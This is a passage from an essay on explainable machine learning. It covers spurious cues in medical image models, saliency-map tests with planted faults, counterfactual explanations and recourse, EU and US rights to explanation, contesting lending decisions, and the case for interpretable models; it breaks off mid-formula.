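The third case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference between the two sources to tell which X-rays were labelled as COVID-19. Their performance fell by half on X-rays from a Spanish region.

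Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, arrows, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This moved the predictions towards the class that the new marker usually appeared with, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position. The results from other hospitals revealed that something was wrong, and the maps then helped to identify the problem.

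### Tests with planted faults

Researchers plant faults in models and check whether people find them, because published successes don't show how often explanations miss a fault. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images was 97 percent accurate on the backgrounds alone. Maps from all 15 explanation methods tested gave the background a lot of weight.

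People made less use of the maps than this suggests. In the same paper, 54 participants rated whether a company should sell various dog classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a spurious cue can make correct predictions throughout such a test.

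Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in photographs of dogs and in X-rays of hands and knees. The network for hand X-rays estimated the patient's stage of growth, and the tag went with children before puberty. The table compares maps from faulty and sound versions of this network, on a scale where 1 means identical and the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity:

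| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a model's reliance on a visible cue if the user already suspects the cue and picks images that contain it. In the second row, the maps gave a false alarm by highlighting the tag when the model didn't rely on it. The third row represents a user who has no tagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps wouldn't alert this user. For three of the methods, the maps of the faulty and sound models differed considerably. But a map of an untagged X-ray can't point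 to the tag, and a developer rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison.

None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV, which tests concepts that the user defines, detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur. Some cues are even harder to detect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. A doctor probably couldn't interpret a heat map of such a cue.

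Adebayo and colleagues also had 200 people rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. Participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training examples gave it 3, the middle of the scale. Only the group that saw TCAV scores and knew in advance about possible spurious cues went lower, with a median of 2. The explanations made people more doubtful, but rarely doubtful enough to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

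A more recent test casts doubt on using maps even for a visible cue that the user suspects. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recreated the horse case with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one set of networks with a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, a second set with it on half of each, and a third set without it. They measured performance as the chance that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The first set scored 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The second set scored 0.89 in both tests, so only the first set had learned to use the watermark as a cue.

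The maps hardly reflected this difference. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice as much importance per pixel as the image as a whole, whichever of the two sets of photographs the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's importance, while the choice of training set explained at most 3 percent.

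Some of this importance may accurately reflect how the networks work. Networks trained on the third set scored 0.90 on photographs without watermarks and 0.87 when half had one, so the watermark affected them. A network trained on the second set may also need to detect the watermark to cancel it out. But a developer wants to know whether the model treats the watermark as evidence of a dog, and she could barely tell that from these maps. The finding doesn't overturn the horse case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had confirmed that fault by moving the tag.

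### How do explanations compare with plainer checks?

Altering test images is a more direct way to check a suspected cue. Adebayo and colleagues used it to check that their planted faults had worked. When they added the cue to images of other classes, faulty models switched to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and sound models less than 10 percent. No map in their study separated the two so clearly. However, the developer must suspect the cue first. A clumsy edit may also change the output just by making the image unfamiliar, which is why DeGrave and colleagues also swapped random patches. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to make realistic changes to chest X-rays for such tests, and notes that with saliency maps, experts must instead review large numbers of images by hand.

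Error rates for subgroups can reveal a fault without any editing. In the tissue example, separate error rates for each combination of hospital and diagnosis would show the problem, given enough images of the rare combinations. But the developer must know which hospital each image came from and think to divide the data that way. Software can also search for groups with many errors, but *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that such a group may not reveal which cue causes its errors.

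Data from another hospital can expose a fault that nobody suspects, as in the COVID-19 case, but may miss it if the same spurious cue is present there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions appeared in both of their datasets, so some of the performance that remained at other hospitals probably also came from spurious cues. They concluded that developers should use explanations as well as outside data before putting a model into clinical use.

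Explanations can probably help reveal faults before they do harm if developers use them to decide what to test. A strange saliency map is a good reason to edit some images and see whether the model's output changes, but a sensible map is weak evidence that the model is sound. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations are worth having even if they can't reliably detect spurious cues, because they can help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. That benefit doesn't reduce the need for other checks before release.

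### Repairing the model

Repairing a text classifier can be as simple as deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people LIME's explanations of the worse newsgroup classifier and asked which words it should ignore. They retrained it without those words and repeated the process twice with new participants. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants weren't experts and had never seen those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of people's time per classifier.

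Images take more work because a cue, such as a plaster on the skin, covers different pixels each time. Plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a skin-cancer model may learn to treat them as a sign of health. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find all the affected images from a few examples. An analyst trains a concept direction on images with and without the cue, as in TCAV, then ranks the whole dataset by how far each image's activations lie along it. Experts check the top-ranked images, correct the labels and repeat. Relevance propagation can then mark the cue's location in each image. Pahde and colleagues used this process to find and reduce faults in models for skin lesions, gut images, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

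Once the developer has a direction *v* for the cue, she can penalise the model for responding to it:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (slope of the score along *v*)²

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is 1.8, the penalty is 3.24*λ*, and further training reduces it by making the score less sensitive to the cue. Another method removes the component along *v* from the network's activations. A third uses a generative model to change each image until the classifier changes its decision. An expert then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label.

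Delzer and Bender compared these methods with two that don't use explanations. One retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and the other trains the network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups on new images. In the second tissue test, only the cancerous tissue came almost entirely from one hospital. In the last test, the network judged the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the spurious cue was their size.

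| Repair | Tissue, both classes skewed | Tissue, one class skewed | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Retrain last layer | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Extra weight on worst groups | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Remove direction | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| Penalise slope | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| Add edited images | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

Repair usually improved accuracy on new images, and repair with edited images did best in six of the nine tests. But the comparison favoured that method, which Bender had helped to develop. It used a network trained on balanced data in place of an expert, while a hospital would need someone to judge about 4,000 edited images. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because it had only 32 examples to learn from for the tissue images. Average accuracy can also hide poor results on one group. In the first tissue test, the model repaired with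 edited images was right on only 45.9 percent of its worst group.

The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the cue, and the table assumes these labels are perfect. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label the images instead, it worked consistently only on simple artificial images. In the first tissue test, it gave no usable labels because it picked out a black bar across a few images instead of the difference in colour. The bar appeared only in healthy tissue, so it could also have been a spurious cue, but it wasn't the one they were trying to remove. In the follicle test, penalising the slope with SpRAy's labels lowered the model's accuracy to 68.8 percent.

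Choosing between repaired versions was also unreliable, because the held-out tissue data contained only two images of each rare combination. One lucky prediction could raise a group's accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. More images of those combinations would have made the choice more reliable and exposed the original fault without the need for a post-hoc explanation.

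## Can an explanation tell people how to change or contest a decision?

A rejected loan applicant needs different things from an explanation than a developer or a loan officer does. She may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may think the refusal was wrong and want grounds to contest it. Researchers often propose counterfactual explanations for both purposes. These describe a changed input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. An applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works.

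### How does software find a counterfactual?

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the model returns the score they want. Their software looks for the input *x*′ that minimises

*λ* [*f*(*x*′) − *y*′]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original input, *y*′ is the target score, and *d* measures how far *x*′ is from *x*. *λ* sets how much weight the search gives to hitting the target. The software finds the best *x*′ for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and searches again, until the score is close enough to the target. A search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the software starts from several random points and keeps the closest result.

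Suppose the loan applicant, with an income of 2 and savings of 1, asks how to get from her score of 7 to the 10 she needs. At least three changes would work:

- Her income rises to about 2.54.
- Her savings rise to 1.6.
- Both rise by about 0.26.

The formula for her score doesn't determine which of these is the smallest change. That depends on *d*, which somebody has to choose.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what each student would need for an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student's earlier grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, and another's had to fall to −1.6. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so the search changed the grade average, even to impossible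 values. The researchers then divided the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median, and added up the results. The first student now needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with the grade average unchanged at 2.7.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure changes in percentiles of the population instead. One of their cost functions is the largest percentile shift in any feature. Another makes changes more expensive near the top, where fewer people are. It takes the share of people above the applicant before the change, divides it by the share above her afterwards, takes the logarithm and adds up the results over the features. If income and savings follow bell curves, the three changes compare as follows, with the lowest cost in each column in bold:

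| Change | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance | Largest percentile shift | Total log-percentile shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 2.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | **1.7** | 1.42 |
| Savings to 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10.4 | **1.06** |
| Both up by 0.26 | **0.53** | **0.37** | 5.5 | 1.09 |

Each change is the smallest by at least one measure. Ustun and colleagues designed the largest percentile shift for auditing models and the logarithmic measure for advising people. But a lender could pick either and give the applicant opposite advice, and neither reflects how hard each change would be for her. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that two lenders could also give conflicting advice because their training data differ. One might treat an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income, and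 the other as equivalent to $10,000.

### Recourse

Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because nobody could follow them. Recourse is a change that a person can actually make and that would reverse the model's decision. Ustun and colleagues look for the easiest action *a* such that the model approves a person with features *x* + *a* and *a* belongs to a set of feasible actions. The set excludes changes to age, for example. It allows someone to gain a doctorate but not to lose one, and only whole numbers of credit cards. For a linear classifier, their program takes under a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none exists. The proof matters because an ordinary search that finds nothing may have missed a feasible action. For other models, they suggest using a local linear approximation, which may find actions but can't prove that there are none.

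They used the program to audit credit models. In one test, they trained models on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders and varied a penalty that reduces the number of features a model uses. Accuracy hardly changed. Everyone had some recourse when the penalty was low, but a high penalty left some people with none and raised the median change required of the others from 20 to 39 percentiles. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which someone who has defaulted can't change. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would fix the problem.

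Another test used a model trained without people under 35. The median young adult then had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 for a model trained on everyone. Accuracy figures alone wouldn't have revealed either problem, so this kind of audit may be the most dependable use of recourse methods. The lender learns about a whole population, and no individual has to act on the result.

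A single recommendation may not suit a particular person, so Ustun and colleagues produce a list. Their program finds the easiest action, rules out other actions that change the same combination of features, and searches again. One person in their data could get credit by raising her most recent payment from $0 to $790, by having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one, or by making a $515 payment and having a zero balance in two of those months. Wachter and colleagues also recommend offering a varied set of counterfactuals, which they get by starting their search from different points.

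A list of recommended changes is sensible only if the actions it treats as feasible are sensible. In the test on young adults, the researchers treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependents. The recommendations for one 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This change would have affected the model's output as predicted, but no lender should recommend it.

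### From a changed number to a real action

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the others fixed, which people often can't do. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment, and advises an applicant to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may still refuse him. If he waits for a raise in his current job, his length of employment grows too, so he needs a smaller raise than the lender said.

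The loan model behaves similarly. If the applicant's savings grow by half a unit for each unit of extra income, an income rise of 0.35 is enough, instead of 0.54. But if she gets the full 0.54 by taking a job in another city, and the move reduces her savings by 0.3 units, her score will be only 7.8.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search for the intervention that takes the least effort rather than the nearest input. A causal model first predicts how each action would affect all the features, and the search then compares the effort required by the actions that lead to approval. This addresses the problem directly, but someone must supply the causal model. Wachter and colleagues left causes out on purpose, because accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. They also wanted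 to help people check their records for mistakes. One wrong entry doesn't cause another, so it is reasonable to change the entries separately for that purpose.

Barocas and colleagues raise several further objections:

- People may miss the exact value. A model might favour applicants who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed longer, so someone who overshoots could be worse off. A counterfactual guarantees the decision only at the point it describes, and Günther and colleagues proved that for complex models it implies nothing certain about other points.
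- A loan isn't only a yes or a no. Advice on how to get a loan at a high interest rate may not help someone who would accept only a low one.
- The same features matter elsewhere in life. Staying in a job to satisfy a lender could mean giving up another job with better health insurance.
- A person may satisfy the model without becoming a better borrower, for instance by borrowing from a relative to raise her savings for a week.

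A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. Offering a list of options avoids some of the intrusion, since she can choose from it based on what she knows about her own life.

### What if the model changes before the person does?

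Raising one's savings can take months, and lenders regularly retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Suppose the applicant raises her savings to 1.6, but the lender has meanwhile retrained its model, shrinking the joint term to 0.8 × *I*²*S*. Her score is now 8.7, and the lender refuses her again. The advice may even contribute to the change. If many people follow it, particularly if they raise their savings without becoming better able to repay, savings will become a worse predictor of repayment and will get less weight in the next model.

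According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect applicants who act in good faith. But it would oblige lenders to make some loans that their current models predict will fail, so they would probably give more cautious advice or put a time limit on it. Without such a promise, a counterfactual describes what would have happened on the day of the decision, and the applicant bears the risk that it will no longer be true when she reapplies.

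### What does the law require?

European law has the most developed rights to explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no binding right to explanation existed.

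Two judgments have since changed this. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who couldn't get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. The agency wouldn't have to explain the decision because it hadn't made one, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

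This was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

The other judgment, on 27 February 2025, settled what the person can ask for. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right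 to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to inform people how far different data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, but the word "could" makes it optional. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion of the right of access for cases involving trade secrets.

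SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes two newer laws that add to these rights. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can request human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. These rights apply even if an employee approves each result, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit. People harmed by such a decision can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

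American credit law takes another approach, which Barocas and colleagues described in 2019. A lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice with the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four, typically ones such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender must give the actual reasons but needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. To find the reasons, official guidance suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or applicants as a whole.

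### Do the methods meet these duties?

A counterfactual is concise and intelligible, and it answers the question in the Court's press release. But if the lender tells the applicant only that savings of 1.6 would have been enough, she can't tell that the lender considered her income. The Court requires that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used and how, so a single counterfactual probably isn't sufficient in Europe.

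Feature attributions cover all the data but are harder to interpret. The applicant's Shapley values, 4 for income and 3 for savings, are both positive, so neither explains the refusal. The American guidance has the same problem. She isn't below the average for all applicants on anything, so with that comparison the lender would have nothing to put in the notice. If she is instead compared with an approved applicant who has the same income, she falls short only on savings. The stated reason therefore depends on the comparison, and the guidance allows more than one.

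Counterfactuals and principal reasons can also conflict. Barocas and colleagues observe that counterfactuals favour what is easy to change, while the strongest reason for a refusal may be something the applicant can't change. If an applicant hears only that a little more income would have helped, she may never learn that her age or an old bankruptcy counted heavily against her, which she would need to know in order to object to the decision.

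*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's duties into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, then ranks explanation methods by how well they meet them. This gives compliance staff a place to start, but any such ranking is limited by the lack of an agreed test of faithfulness. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so. It also reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

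One reply to this pessimism is that the Court tied the explanation to a purpose, enabling people to challenge decisions, and didn't prescribe a technique. A lender could list the data it used, describe in plain words how each item counted, and add one or two counterfactuals. This would probably serve an applicant better than any single method. Huang and Grote cite philosophers who object instead that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions, which often explain their decisions poorly. Some institutions may do so, but that could equally be a reason to ask more of them.

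### Grounds for contesting a decision

Someone who asks for recourse accepts the decision and tries to do better next time, while someone who contests it argues that it was wrong when the lender made it. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision.

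A counterfactual can help most clearly in cases of discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race would have got her the loan, she has a strong basis for demanding a review. In the law-school network's table of results, the nearest counterfactual that gave each of the two black students an average prediction changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

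A counterfactual is often only part of the case for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs on the basis of a personality test. His case depends on the counterfactual that employers would have offered him an interview if his test results had been better. But he would also have to show that his illness caused the results and was irrelevant to the work. If a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, there may be no race feature for a counterfactual to change.

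Recourse and contestability also need different counterfactuals. Advice shouldn't suggest changing race, sex or age, because people can't change them, but a search for discrimination has to change these features, both singly and in combination. For example, a model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same record. With ten yes-or-no features that a lender may not use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. A computer can check them quickly, but an applicant could hardly read the results.

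### Why an error nearby isn't enough

A decision can also be wrong without being discriminatory. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine whether explanations can reveal such errors. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the lender's cut-off and the true chance of repayment among people with the applicant's features. People can't see that chance, but they have intuitions about it, such as that very similar applicants should get the same decision.

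Suppose the loan applicant learns that she would have been approved with savings of 1.6, and argues that the difference is too small to justify a different result. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of the two cases, but not necessarily hers. Perhaps someone with savings of 1.6 should also be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual conflicts with a correct intuition of this kind, the conflict shows only that the lender made a wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar to her. The intuition may also be mistaken, since small differences sometimes matter. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

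Similar results hold for two other methods, LIME and anchors. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval, which she may reasonably find absurd. Under certain conditions, it follows that the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near her case, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. If an anchor shows that the model refuses nearly everyone with features that should guarantee approval, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near her case, but her own refusal may still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could accept all of this and still stand by its refusal.

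Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend three other kinds of evidence:

1. *Conflicting models.* Developers make arbitrary choices during training, such as the random starting weights. If equally good models produced by the same process disagree about the applicant, her result depended partly on those choices.
2. *Wrong data.* If the lender recorded the applicant's savings too low, its own model may approve her once the figure is corrected. To reject this argument, the lender would have to question its own model.
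3. *Missing evidence.* A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of her essay, which the detection software never considered. A person then has to judge how much difference they make.

Wrong data gives the strongest grounds of the three, because the applicant can prove the mistake and rerun the model. Conflicting models are weaker evidence than they may appear. Suppose seven of ten equally good models refuse the applicant and three approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model picked at random from such a group has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her, because either the three or the seven must be wrong. But that figure isn't the chance that her own refusal was wrong, because she already knows the lender's model was one of the seven, and if refusal was correct, that model made no error. The disagreement does show that her case was close, which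 seems a fair reason for a person to look at it again.

They argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover missing evidence, and Recital 71 asks organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, since lenders would have to train several models and respond to everything applicants submit.

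The theorems don't cover discrimination, because the researchers deliberately set ethical objections aside. If changing only an applicant's race would change the decision, she can object to how the model treated her without showing that it was wrong about whether she would repay. The theorems also don't rule out using a suspicious explanation to ask for a review, if the threshold for a review is low enough. They show that explanations of this kind can't by themselves establish that a refusal was a mistake.

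### When the explainer has something to lose

An organisation that explains its own decisions may not want people to contest them. Günther and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and others, *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*, which found that such explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal settings. Part of the difficulty is that the provider can choose among many explanations. The lender in the loan example could truthfully tell the applicant about income, savings or both, and could defend any of these choices with a published measure of distance. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender might recommend the changes that lead to its most profitable loan.

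Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest requiring the explanation that best shows why the model decided as it did, but Huang and Grote don't think this is enough. In their example, a job applicant, Kenji, would have been hired with one more year of experience, and the employer's software reports this as the smallest change. He would also have been hired if he were white. He should be able to contest his rejection even if race wasn't the main reason for it, and an honest report of the main reason wouldn't show that race made a difference.

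Their alternative is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues make nearly the same proposal, so that people can rerun a decision with corrected data. People would then choose the questions instead of the organisation, which suits both purposes. The loan applicant could enter the savings she expects to have in six months, and Kenji could enter a different race and leave everything else the same. This approach wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what to ask, and people might need expert help to choose their questions.

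Lenders will object that answering queries reveals their models. Anyone who knew that the loan score had the form *aI* + *bS* + *cI*²*S* could work out *a*, *b* and *c* from three well-chosen queries. Real models have far more parameters, but people can pool their results, and Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reconstruct SCHUFA's score. Returning the decision instead of the score would slow this down. Another option, based on the Court's procedure for trade secrets, is for a regulator or court to run the queries for the applicant, without the lender publishing anything.

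## Should high-stakes decisions use models that people can read instead?

A lender could avoid many problems with post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable-by-design model, so that people read the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this in three steps:

1. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong.
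2. On many problems with meaningful features, such as age, income or past offences, readable models are as accurate as black boxes.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models wherever equally accurate ones exist.

### Must an explanation sometimes be wrong?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first, like LIME's surrogate. Her argument works for such models. If a surrogate agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

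A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If so, the race term may only have compensated for nonlinear effects that a linear model can't represent.

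But an explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model. A Shapley value is an exact answer to a narrow question, and Rudin suggests calling such results "summary statistics" instead of explanations. A complete reason for one decision can also be much shorter than the model. In another of her examples, a lender refuses anyone who meets any of a long list of conditions, so an applicant who meets one needs to hear only that condition. The first step therefore shows that a simple copy of a complicated model will contain errors, but not that every post-hoc explanation is false.

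### Are readable models as accurate?

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched for a short list of rules to fit records from Broward County, Florida, and produced this one:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
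- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that COMPAS and a short list of readable rules have similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data. This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one against black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

Credit scoring offers a fairer comparison. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable model, which won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, had earlier found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, according to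 *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), compared several models on two medical tasks. One was to predict which of 14,199 pneumonia patients would die, and the other was to predict which of about 297,000 hospital patients would return within 30 days. The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random patient who died (or returned) above a random patient who didn't:

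| Model | Type | Pneumonia deaths | Returns to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | Readable | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model did as well as the best black box on both tasks. The table omits the neural networks from a 1990s study of the same pneumonia patients. Those networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them level with the additive model or slightly ahead. On another dataset in that study, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. A hospital that tried only logistic regression could wrongly conclude that it needed a black box.

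Most of these comparisons come from people who build readable models. Rudin argues that there is also a bias against such models, because reviewers often reject papers that report no gain in accuracy, which gives researchers a reason to tune older, simpler methods badly. She adds that reading a model can help improve its accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, which revealed errors in the data that the team could correct.

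If a readable model is as accurate as a black-box model, the lender can use it without losing accuracy and no longer has to ask whether an explanation is faithful. This argument hardly depends on whether post-hoc explanations must be wrong.

### The asthma rule

The 1990s study aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One program in the study learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have taken away the care that kept them alive. As with other spurious cues, a test on held-out records couldn't reveal the danger.

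The researchers assumed that their neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive extra care, and a network might therefore recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

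Caruana and colleagues returned to these patients with a model of the form

score = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

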